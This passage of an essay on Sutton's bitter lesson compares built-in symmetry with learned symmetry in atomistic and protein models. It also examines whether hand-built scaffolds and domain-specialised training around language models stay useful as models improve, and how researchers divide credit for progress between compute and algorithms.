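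Two groups took opposite approaches to building large models of materials. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained an unconstrained network called PET in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, while Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained equivariant networks in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*. Both groups trained their largest models on the same three collections of crystal structures, about 113 million structures in all.

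| Measure | PET (unconstrained) | NequIP-OAM-XL (equivariant) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 730 million | 32 million |
| Error in thermal conductivity | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| Error in predicted crystal geometry | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The two perform almost equally well. If the gap that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured had kept growing at the same rate, an unconstrained network should have been far behind at this scale. Bigi and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PET on drug-like molecules and compared it with eSEN on seven groups of test molecules. PET predicted energies more accurately in all seven groups and forces more accurately in five. It made three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, so they estimate that the total compute was about the same.

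The benchmark for materials may not be able to distinguish the two approaches. Kavanagh and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 10.5 million to 113 million structures improved their predictions of which materials are stable much less than the earlier trend suggested. The errors were concentrated in compounds of metals such as vanadium and manganese, for which the training data are inconsistent. Their largest model also improved less than they had expected from the results of its smaller versions. This could be the start of a plateau, but the inconsistent data could equally be the cause.

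Each group developed the kind of network it found competitive, so each had reason to tune that kind carefully. Software matters too. Kavanagh and colleagues made equivariant networks train 5 to 10 times faster just by improving the code, a gain as large as many of the head starts in this field.

### Systems that dropped the symmetry

Some prominent systems in chemistry and biology have followed Sutton's advice. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (2023), whose title alludes to Sutton's essay, deals with conformers, the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers of both systems found no benefit in equivariant networks and used data augmentation instead.

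*SimpleFold* (2025) removes more of the built-in knowledge from protein folding. Its model uses general-purpose building blocks, learns the symmetries from data, and performs competitively on standard tests with 3 billion parameters.

These systems show that a leading model can do without built-in knowledge of rotation, but they don't show when computation overtakes built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 3 changed many things at once. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, describes how the new model replaced a central part of AlphaFold 2 with a simpler one and extended the system from proteins to DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 also still uses alignments of related protein sequences, which biologists know contain information about structure, so it dropped one piece of knowledge but kept a more valuable one.

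### Sorting the outcomes

Six of the comparisons are close enough to controlled experiments to sort. A positive gap means the system with more built-in knowledge did better.

| Study | Smallest scale | Largest scale | Tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Ahead by a few points (1.3 million images) | Behind by 1 point (303 million) | Similar settings, older convolutional design | Crossover |
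| Smith and colleagues | Not compared | Level (3 to 4 billion images) | Separate teams | No difference |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Error 2.3 times lower (10¹⁶ operations) | Error 1.8 times lower (10¹⁹) | Both by hand | Lasting head start |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Error 1.3 times lower (10¹⁵ operations) | Error 4.4 times lower (10¹⁷) | Partial, with a basic unconstrained design | Head start that grows |
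| Kreiman and colleagues | Not compared | Roughly level (1 billion parameters) | Equal training compute | No difference |
| Bigi and colleagues | Not compared | Level (about 113 million structures) | Separate teams | No difference |

Built-in knowledge gave a lasting advantage in the experiments with small budgets, while models with and without it tied in those with large budgets. The value of built-in symmetry may fade as scale grows, which would support a mild version of Sutton's claim. Or the developers of the large unconstrained models may have worked harder on them than Brehmer and Ngo's teams worked on theirs. To find out, one team would have to tune both kinds of network equally well and train them across the whole range of budgets. Either way, the only crossover in the table involves convolution, and it disappeared once somebody trained a better convolutional network.

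### Exact symmetries and rules of thumb

An exact symmetry can't mislead a network, so the case for leaving it out depends on how much effort it takes to build in compared with learning it from data. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many altered copies of an example a network would need to learn each symmetry of a group of atoms. For rotation they estimate about 20,000, which is feasible when a large dataset already contains similar groups at many angles. Relabelling the atoms also leaves the physics unchanged, but 30 neighbouring atoms have 30! possible orders, or about 10³². Nearly all modern networks of this kind therefore build in the relabelling symmetry, including those their designers call unconstrained. These counts may be too high, because a network can generalise from fewer copies. Kreiman and colleagues saw a transformer learn the relabelling symmetry from data, but they recommend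 building it in anyway because doing so is easy.

Knowledge that is correct in principle can still produce a plateau if the code implements it with a shortcut. Equivariant networks describe the directions of neighbouring atoms with a series of increasingly detailed patterns. Each level of detail adds steeply to the computation, so designers usually stop at the fourth level or earlier. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested the effect of this cutoff on slightly disturbed gold crystals. In a perfect crystal of this type, the patterns below the fourth level cancel out, so a network that stops earlier has almost no directional information to use. Such networks could sometimes fit the one crystal they trained on, but on 99 others they often did no better than predicting zero. Including all the levels solved the problem, which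 shows that the plateau came from the shortcut rather than the symmetry, as with the pattern-checking code in the chess model.

A symmetry that a network learns holds only approximately, and only for data similar to its training data. *Screw Attention* (2026) tested networks that control a jointed mechanism, and an unconstrained network succeeded 97.7% of the time, nearly as often as an equivariant one. The experimenters then changed the reference frames that describe the mechanism's parts, without retraining the networks. The equivariant network still succeeded 98.6% of the time, while the unconstrained one fell to 46.0% on average. Its results varied so widely between runs that some of the unconstrained networks must have succeeded often and others hardly at all. A benchmark that always uses the same frames would not have shown this difference between the two designs.

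Approximate symmetry is often good enough, and Abbott and colleagues found that larger unconstrained networks both broke the symmetry less and made smaller errors. Small violations of the symmetry can even help. In an exactly equivariant model, the forces in one unstable form of titanium cancel completely, so the simulated crystal stays in that form. In PET, an unconstrained model, small symmetry errors push the crystal into a more stable arrangement.

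These experiments provide little evidence about rules of thumb. The closest example is convolution's assumption that nearby pixels matter most, which is only roughly true but did not clearly lose at scale. Sutton's examples include phonemes and hand-made chess rules, which are more specific than a preference for nearby pixels and more often wrong. No study in the table added knowledge of that kind to a modern network and then increased the compute, so this part of his claim has the least experimental evidence, although it looks strongest in the historical record.

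### When the data cannot grow

In some fields, compute grows every year but the amount of data does not. Brehmer and colleagues simulated this by fixing the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and cutting the number of distinct examples by up to a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's lead over the ordinary transformer widened considerably as examples became scarcer. But the ordinary transformer caught up when they trained it on rotated, shifted and reflected copies of its examples, provided it could go through them thousands of times.

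Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran a similar test with 1% of their molecules, about 340,000, and 100 passes through them. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually began to memorise its examples and stopped improving. With augmentation, its error kept falling at the same rate as with fresh data, but it continued to fall further behind eSEN.

Compute can partly replace missing data, but only where somebody knows which changes to an example leave the right answer unchanged. A doctor's rule of thumb about a rare disease usually doesn't provide a way to generate correct examples of new patients.

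A researcher with little data can also start with a model already trained on a related task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted their networks to 19 image tasks with only 1,000 training examples each, and the largest Vision Transformer averaged 77.6% accuracy, slightly above the best ResNet's 76.3%. The Transformer had less built-in knowledge of images, but it had already learned from 303 million of them. Bigi and colleagues likewise adapted a model trained on a large set of materials to a much smaller set. The adapted model had half the error of a model trained on the small set alone, and adapting it took less than a twentieth as many passes through the data.

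For proteins, the extra data came from older models. Experiments have determined the structures of only a little over 200,000 proteins and protein complexes. SimpleFold also trained on about 9 million structures that these models predicted, many of them by AlphaFold 2, whose designers had built in a great deal of knowledge about proteins and geometry. SimpleFold's network could be simple partly because that knowledge had already shaped its training data, as with Stockfish's first neural networks.

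## Hand-built procedures around language models

The experiments on photographs and molecules hardly tested rules of thumb, but the software around language models contains many. A language model takes in text and outputs text, so it can't open a file or run a program unless other software does this for it. That software, called a scaffold or harness, is the code and instructions people write to direct how the model works through a task.

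The simplest scaffold for a programming task is a loop that sends the model the task, runs any command in the reply, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, until a reply indicates that the task is finished. An elaborate scaffold also prescribes the steps. It may require a written plan first, give parts of the job to separate copies of the model, or collect a hundred answers and choose among them by a fixed rule. Each addition reflects somebody's idea of how to do the task well or where the model tends to go wrong.

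Scaffolds are a convenient way to test Sutton's claim because a stronger model comes out every few months and anyone can run the old scaffold with it. The test is rough because new models use new data and better training methods as well as more compute.

### OpenAI's entries in programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks, easier versions that earn some of the points, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the scaffold, which worked in five steps:

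1. Split each problem into its subtasks and write a separate prompt for each.
2. Collect 10,000 programs from the model for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on random test inputs, using code that the model wrote to generate and check them. Group the programs whose outputs all match.
4. Score each group with a learned estimate of quality, minus penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group.
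5. Submit the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest, until the 50 submissions run out.

OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection rules added 57. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model's programs could therefore have earned 206 points more than a random choice, and the selection rules captured little more than a quarter of that gain.

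OpenAI later gave the same six problems to its next model, o3, with a much simpler scaffold. The scaffold gave o3 each problem whole, collected 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. o3 scored 395.64 points under the same limit of 50 submissions. During training, it had also learned a check that resembles the third step of the old scaffold. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 wrote a second, slower but simpler program and compared their outputs.

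Ratings on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, separate the contributions more clearly.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi without its scaffold | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the published example tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full scaffold | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The full scaffold added 407 points, of which 285 came from its simplest rule and 122 from all the grouping and scoring. Moving to o3 added 510.

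This looks like Sutton's pattern within a single generation of models, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, and the version it tested on the olympiad was also trained on newer data. The prompts differed too, and o3 used fewer samples, which should have put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI did not report a score for o3 inside the o1-ioi scaffold, so the old rules might still have helped it.

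Even o3 relied on some selection among its attempts. In the Codeforces tests, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 attempts at each problem, and the system could submit ten. For one difficult problem, only 6 attempts were correct, so ten random picks would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct one, but the first program the system submitted was correct. This selection is a form of search guided by learning, which Sutton recommends.

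OpenAI simplified its contest systems further in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that the company entered that year's IOI with general models and a light scaffold that used another model and a basic heuristic to choose among their answers. The system reached the 98th percentile. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model itself could beat any scaffold the team might devise. A month later, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the final of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying the models used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever".

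Models may not be able to absorb every scaffold in this way. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model can be capable of each step of a scaffold but unable to represent the whole procedure. Such a model may need to be larger, or to reason for more steps, before it can do without the outside code.

### Agents that query databases

Engineers have built specialised agents that let companies query their databases in ordinary language. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which has a terminal and a file system but no procedure for databases. The paper tests both kinds of agent with three OpenAI models: o3 from early 2025, GPT-5 from mid-2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol from mid-2026.

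On TAG-Bench, where questions combine exact calculation with general knowledge, the human-designed agent running on o3 was more accurate than the coding agent on the same model and used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). With GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding agent did better on both measures and was about as accurate as queries written by experts. On DAB, a benchmark of longer analyses across several databases, switching from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the coding agent's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points and cut the number of steps it took to about a quarter. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was also well ahead of the human-designed agent on this benchmark.

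So on TAG-Bench the built-in procedure went from an advantage to a disadvantage in little more than a year. But the human-designed agent on that benchmark was only a partial reconstruction of Agentar-Scale-SQL, a leading system whose full code is not public. Patel and colleagues used its published prompt and let the model revise each query once after seeing the result. They left out the unavailable parts, which generate several queries, revise them and select the best. The complete system would probably have done better with every model, and might have kept its lead for longer. The coding agent could also take any number of steps, while the reconstruction could revise only once, and a strong model can gain more from extra steps than a weak one.

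Patel and colleagues also found that more than 60% of the coding agent's remaining failures with GPT-5.6 Sol involved knowledge of the particular data, such as using the wrong table, misreading a question, or matching records by the wrong identifier. The figure is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the failures into categories. It is plausible, though, because a model cannot learn from public text which of a company's two revenue tables the finance department trusts.

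They then tested whether notes prepared in advance would help. GPT-5.6 Sol studied records of 12 earlier questions, including whether each answer had been correct, and wrote a page of advice. With this advice in its prompt, the coding agent answered about eight more of 42 other questions correctly, a gain of 19 percentage points. The notes took less than three minutes to write and cost $1.09.

Patel and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the data environment is what will stay valuable. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the notes that raised accuracy contained general working rules, such as removing duplicate records by their identifier and checking for ties before listing a top ten. The prompt had forbidden any mention of particular datasets. A second set of notes, which described the databases, took almost an hour to write and cost $9.60. These notes saved the agent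 a good deal of exploration, but accuracy fell slightly. Patel and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on them too much.

The successful notes closely resemble the rules of thumb that Sutton expects to become obsolete, except that a model extracted them from experience. People contributed too, since their instructions for writing the notes already listed the kinds of mistake to look for, including ties, date boundaries and mismatched identifiers.

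### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

If models learn to do what their scaffolds do, a good scaffold should help a strong model less than a weak one. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, seem to show this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, repaired between 23.2% and 38.8% of the bugs, depending on its scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

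The gain narrows partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. The better scaffold eliminated about 20% of GPT-4o's failures and 16% of Opus's, a much smaller difference. The Opus figures mix two versions of the model, so some of that 16% may be due to the newer version.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Chinese open-weight models with a minimal scaffold and an elaborate one on three kinds of programming task. For repairing bugs, the elaborate scaffold helped weak models most. For open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch, it could help strong models more, because only they could use the extra components. When Hu and colleagues added components to the minimal scaffold one at a time, structured tools for reading and editing files consistently helped. Compressing the record of earlier work could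 make the results worse, as could adding helpers with general roles such as "architecture design".

Other tests also found no steady decline in the benefit of scaffolds as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested a prediction, registered in advance, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold when answering questions that require tools such as web search. According to the summary in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds changed a model's accuracy by up to 28 points, and the most capable of the five models gained the most on the harder questions. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), improved scaffolds helped the weakest and strongest models less than those in between. Weak models often failed to follow the added instructions, while strong ones already solved most of the tasks.

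A higher average score can also hide a loss of ability on harder problems. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), an optimised scaffold let a model with 8 billion parameters beat a related 32-billion-parameter model on average across a set of factual questions. But the smaller model was less able to solve the harder problems than it had been with its original scaffold.

Sometimes a hand-built step makes a model perform worse. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a test of finding information on the web in which the scaffold originally passed the full output of every tool to the model. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter those outputs, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

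### Models specialised by training

Another way to specialise a language model is to train it on text from one field. Bloomberg did this in 2023 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model whose training text was about half financial. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, soon did better at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions about company reports, though BloombergGPT kept a lead in picking out names. GPT-4 probably took around a hundred times as much compute to train, so Bloomberg may have used its budget well and still lost to a company that could spend far more.

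Medicine went through a similar sequence. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further training on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4, which had no special medical training, and a scaffold called Medprompt. Medprompt gave the model similar solved questions as examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and chose the most common answer over several runs with the options in different orders. A year later the same group reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, did better than GPT-4 with Medprompt without using any of these steps, and that showing it solved examples lowered its score.

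Those comparisons were between models from different companies with different budgets. In 2024 Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared each medical model with the general model it was built from, and chose the best prompt for each separately. Given three solved examples, the medical version was clearly better in only 12% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38%. The rest were ties. Much of the apparent benefit in earlier work had come from using prompts that suited the medical model. The training data for general models already includes a lot of medical text, so training on more of it may add little.

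More recent results in programming show that specialising can still give a large head start. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two general Nvidia models on contest problems, using up to 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model. The table shows the average share of points earned with a single attempt at each problem of the 2025 olympiad.

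| Model | Parameters active at a time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (general) | 3 billion | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC (specialised) | 3 billion | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (general) | 55 billion | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (specialised) | 55 billion | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | – | 66.0% |

Specialised training let the small model overtake a general relative with 18 times as many active parameters, although it stayed slightly behind on two other contest benchmarks. The large model gained much less, partly because it started with a higher score and partly because it received less training. GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored higher than all of them. When Ficek and colleagues trained the large model on GLM-5.2's solutions, its score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score. Specialising was clearly worthwhile for someone who can afford to run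 only a small model, but someone with access to the best general model would have done better to use that.

### A system built for one contest

Ficek and colleagues also tested the opposite of Brown's forecast by building a system specifically for the 2026 olympiad. They started with GenCorrect, their standard scaffold for programming contests, which runs for five rounds. In each round, it generates up to 200 programs per problem, picks ten that differ from one another, and submits them. It then puts their scores and three earlier programs into the prompts for the next round.

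They made several changes for the contest and tested them on the 2025 problems. They trained the large model on GLM-5.2's solutions. They stored its parameters at lower precision, which cut its single-attempt score by 6.6 percentage points but made it 3.7 times as fast. In the last round they generated 1,000 programs instead of 200, ran them on test inputs produced by code the model had written, and ranked them with a scoring script the model wrote for each problem. This brought back part of the method o1-ioi had used two years earlier.

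The system ran during the contest on up to 760 GPUs, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 points. The best human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system was the first AI known to have beaten every human contestant on a set of IOI problems, though the organisers did not supervise the run.

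The changes made for the contest had little measurable effect. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard scaffold averaged 521.72 points, which would also have beaten every student. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the contest system's lead of less than 14 points over that average could easily be luck.

The standard scaffold raised scores substantially. On the 2025 problems, one attempt by the original specialised large model earned about 304 points, while five rounds of GenCorrect earned 502. The large model also gained more between the first and last rounds (158 points) than the small one did (108). Submitting 200 programs per problem with no feedback would have earned 505, so the scaffold mostly served to get the benefit of 200 submissions from the 50 allowed. Much of o1-ioi's scaffold also existed to make better use of limited submissions. A company that can run its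 own tests without limit has less need for such rules.

GenCorrect also contains less knowledge of the contest than o1-ioi's scaffold did. It gives the model all the subtasks together and lets it choose which to work on, which Ficek and colleagues say greatly reduces the number of programs it needs. GenCorrect relies mainly on repeated sampling and feedback, which become more useful with more computation. Brown's forecast may still hold for OpenAI's own models, but the models Ficek and colleagues trained gained a great deal from a scaffold. On the 2025 problems, with 10 submissions a round, their large model needed three rounds of GenCorrect to pass the gold threshold of 438.3 points, and their small model needed four.

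### How long a scaffold has to last

Anthropic has documented how long individual parts of a scaffold lasted. The scaffold, which it described in March 2026, builds complete applications over several hours. An earlier version had to clear the model's working text regularly and restart from a written summary, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish when it seemed to be running out of space. Opus 4.5, released eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, hardly did this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the restarts as "dead weight" by then. Anthropic removed a rule that made the model build one feature at a time when Opus 4.6 arrived about ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

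Two parts remained, a planner that expands a short request into a full specification and an evaluator that tries out the finished application and reports faults. Without the planner, the model built something less ambitious. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator still found missing functions, such as a recording button that did not record, but it had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model handled reliably alone. These judgments come from an engineer's experience with a few applications, and Anthropic gives no scores for them.

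These procedures can become obsolete in less time than it takes to review a machine learning paper. The model that made the restarts unnecessary came eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, whereas NeurIPS took four and a half months to review papers in 2026.

Whether a short-lived scaffold is worth building depends on how soon it pays for itself:

months to break even = cost of building / (monthly value of extra successes − monthly cost of running and upkeep).

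Suppose two engineers build a scaffold in a month at a total cost of $40,000. Their company gives the agent 2,000 tasks a month, and the scaffold raises its success rate by 10 percentage points. The 200 extra successes are worth $100 each, or $20,000 a month. Extra computation costs $4,000 a month and upkeep costs $1,000, which leaves a monthly gain of $15,000.

| Useful life | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
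| 2 months | −$10,000 |
| 2.7 months | $0 |
| 6 months | +$50,000 |
| 12 months | +$140,000 |

A company with only 200 tasks a month would need more than five years to recover the same cost, so it should wait for the next model. The month engineers spend building the scaffold also shortens the time it is useful. If they start on the day a model comes out and its successor arrives eight weeks later, half of those eight weeks will have passed before anyone uses the scaffold.

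Scaffolds may also lose their value gradually instead of all at once. Suppose a new model arrives every two months and each one halves the scaffold's benefit, while the running costs stay the same. After running costs, the scaffold earns $30,000 in its first two months and $10,000 in the next two, which together cover the $40,000 cost of building it. It earns nothing in the two months after that, and then starts to lose money.

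The owner avoids that loss only by noticing in time. Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, complains that programmers keep using such procedures for months after a new model has made the procedures useless, though he accepts that many still help people who run small models on their own computers. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the habit he describes is the commitment to past work that Sutton blames for the long-run loss. Removing parts is also hard. When Anthropic's engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time, a method called ablation.

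Making scaffolds cheaper does the most to make them worth building. The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the database agent cost $1.09 to generate and would pay for themselves with the first extra correct answer, although somebody also had to write the instructions and supply 12 questions with known answers. If each new model can write its own notes this cheaply, it hardly matters that the notes are useful only until the next model arrives.

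## How much of the progress came from computation, and how much from human ideas and data

Even the database agent's notes depended on human preparation. Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 2019 that Sutton leaves out this sort of work. In his view, when researchers stop writing down what they know about a task, the human ingenuity only moves to designing a network, preparing its training data and building chips to run it.

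One of Brooks's examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The colour a camera records differs from an object's real colour in complicated ways, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of training images. An engineer could build in a step that corrects the colours, or a team could collect and label enough images for the network to learn the correction, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge.

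He concluded that researchers should compare all the resources each approach uses, including labour, money and electricity. In 2019 the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. He also warned that computation would get cheaper more slowly, since some chip designers reported that the computation on a single chip would take 20 years to double instead of one. That was too pessimistic for AI chips, whose performance per dollar still doubles in under two years. But part of this improvement comes from circuits that engineers designed for neural networks, which supports his point about where people applied their ingenuity.

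### Designing a learner

People still do a lot of work, but designing a system that learns is different from writing down what it should learn. To find pedestrians, Dalal and Triggs had to decide which properties of an outline matter. The designer of a convolutional network has to know that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, but needn't know what a pedestrian looks like. Sutton makes roughly the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, where he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation instead of with human input.

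This difference affects the total cost, because people can reuse a learner across tasks. Suppose expert rules cost $1 million per task, while a general learner costs $10 million to design plus $200,000 of compute per task. With these invented figures, rules are cheaper for up to 12 tasks and the learner is cheaper from the 13th. If another group has already paid for the learner and published it, the learner is cheaper even for a single task.

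One useful test of where the progress came from is whether people have to contribute more as the system improves. A grandmaster who wants a rule-based program to handle more positions has to write more rules. AlphaZero's designers didn't have to add anything for the program to play a million games against itself instead of a thousand. Image recognition trained on labelled photographs does require more human work as it grows, because people have to label each new photograph. On this point, Brooks's objection is stronger for image recognition than for self-play.

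### Language models as a hard case

Language models are harder to classify. The compute needed to train one is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, measured in tokens. Developers usually get the most from a training budget by increasing N and D in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much text, and people wrote nearly all the text that the early models learned from. By the test above, these models need a growing human contribution. But the authors wrote for other reasons, and the developer pays for little of their labour.

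Rogers argues that a language model must depend on human knowledge, because human knowledge is a large part of what it models. A game-playing program can produce new information by playing, but a language model can't produce facts about the world by inventing them. Rogers accepts that artificial examples can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer, but says that the content must keep coming from people.

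Many researchers who build language models see them as the clearest success of Sutton's lesson. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) writes that researchers at leading laboratories ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from extra computation without further work. They assume that language models pass this test because the models improve predictably with compute. This view has a lot in its favour, since the same network and training objective work for law, chemistry and cooking, and nobody has to write a grammar or a dictionary for any of them.

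Sutton disagrees. He told Patel in September 2025 that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make language models another example of an approach built on human knowledge being overtaken. Part of his objection is that a program that acts in the world finds out whether its action worked, whereas a model that imitates text learns what a person would say. Patel replied that imitation could provide a starting point for reinforcement learning to improve on, and that a model trained in this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

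Patel later accepted several of Sutton's criticisms, including that language models don't keep learning while people use them. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he still thought imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He says they first made it possible to use far more computation, but the finite supply of internet text will eventually limit them. According to a report on one of his lectures in The Tech (2026), he considers them a "dead end" for superintelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company to build systems that learn continually, so he now has a commercial interest in this forecast.

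Sutton also calls training on synthetic data, meaning data generated by programs, "a big mistake", because he thinks the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. Javed adds that human experts have to decide which synthetic data is good. When their interviewer mentioned that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to fix the simulator each time it turns out to differ from real roads.

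Javed's argument is weaker where a program can check the answers. A computer can test a solution to a programming contest problem or verify a formal proof without an expert reviewing each one. People still choose the problems and write the checker, but that work doesn't have to grow with the number of attempts.

The disagreement between Sutton and Patel resembles the comparison between AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them and beat Master in a match. Nobody has yet built a language equivalent of Zero that learned from experience alone and can do the same range of work as a model that started from text. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether starting from text does lasting harm.

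If the training text counts as built-in knowledge, language models are evidence against Sutton's claim that systems rich in human knowledge plateau, because they have kept improving through enormous increases in compute. If it doesn't count, they are a great success for a general method. Sutton's position that they are both a knowledge-rich system and a success for a general method is reasonable, but then they can't serve as clear evidence for his claim.

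### Marcus's objection in late 2026

In 2020, Marcus objected that Sutton's examples were all closed-ended, and he tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on everyday situations. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it generated "at my mom's house" as their location. Given one in which two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it generated seventeen as the total. Marcus concluded in *The Next Decade in AI* that systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they had structured internal models of the world to reason over.

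Current language models answer such questions easily, although nobody gave them a hand-written model of dry cleaning. A defender of Marcus could say the models have learned structured representations for themselves. If so, he could still be right about what intelligence needs, but this would not support his recommendation that researchers put human knowledge back at the centre. He also wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and that part of his recommendation did come true in another way. Today's agents regularly run programs, which are symbolic, and the models write most of these programs themselves.

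Marcus's distinction between closed and open-ended tasks remains useful. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures. Marcus's example of an open-ended task was interpreting and evaluating a news story, which no program can reliably score. Language models do this much better than GPT-2 did, but more of that ability comes from human text and judgments.

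### How researchers divide the credit

In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider measured how much computation had contributed to progress in SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. They ran old solvers on new computers and new solvers on old ones. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on modern hardware, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better machines.

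Nobody can run this experiment on large language models, because no computer from 2012 could train one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard test texts. They then fitted a formula in which the prediction error depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the date:

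error = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt).

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and the researchers estimate the constants A, B, α, β, a and b from the data. If a 2020 model predicts better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, then under this formula the difference counts as progress in algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

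Extrapolating from such estimates, they calculate that better algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. The physical compute used for training grew about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in the models' predictions, which requires a rule for sharing credit. Suppose extra compute would cut a program's error from 0.60 to 0.30, a better algorithm would cut it to 0.40, and both together would cut it to 0.20. Counting compute first gives it 0.30 of the 0.40 total improvement, or 75%. Counting the algorithm first gives compute 0.20, or 50%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives compute 62.5%. Using this method, they credit scaling with 60–95% of the gains and algorithms with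 5–40%, depending on which models they compare.

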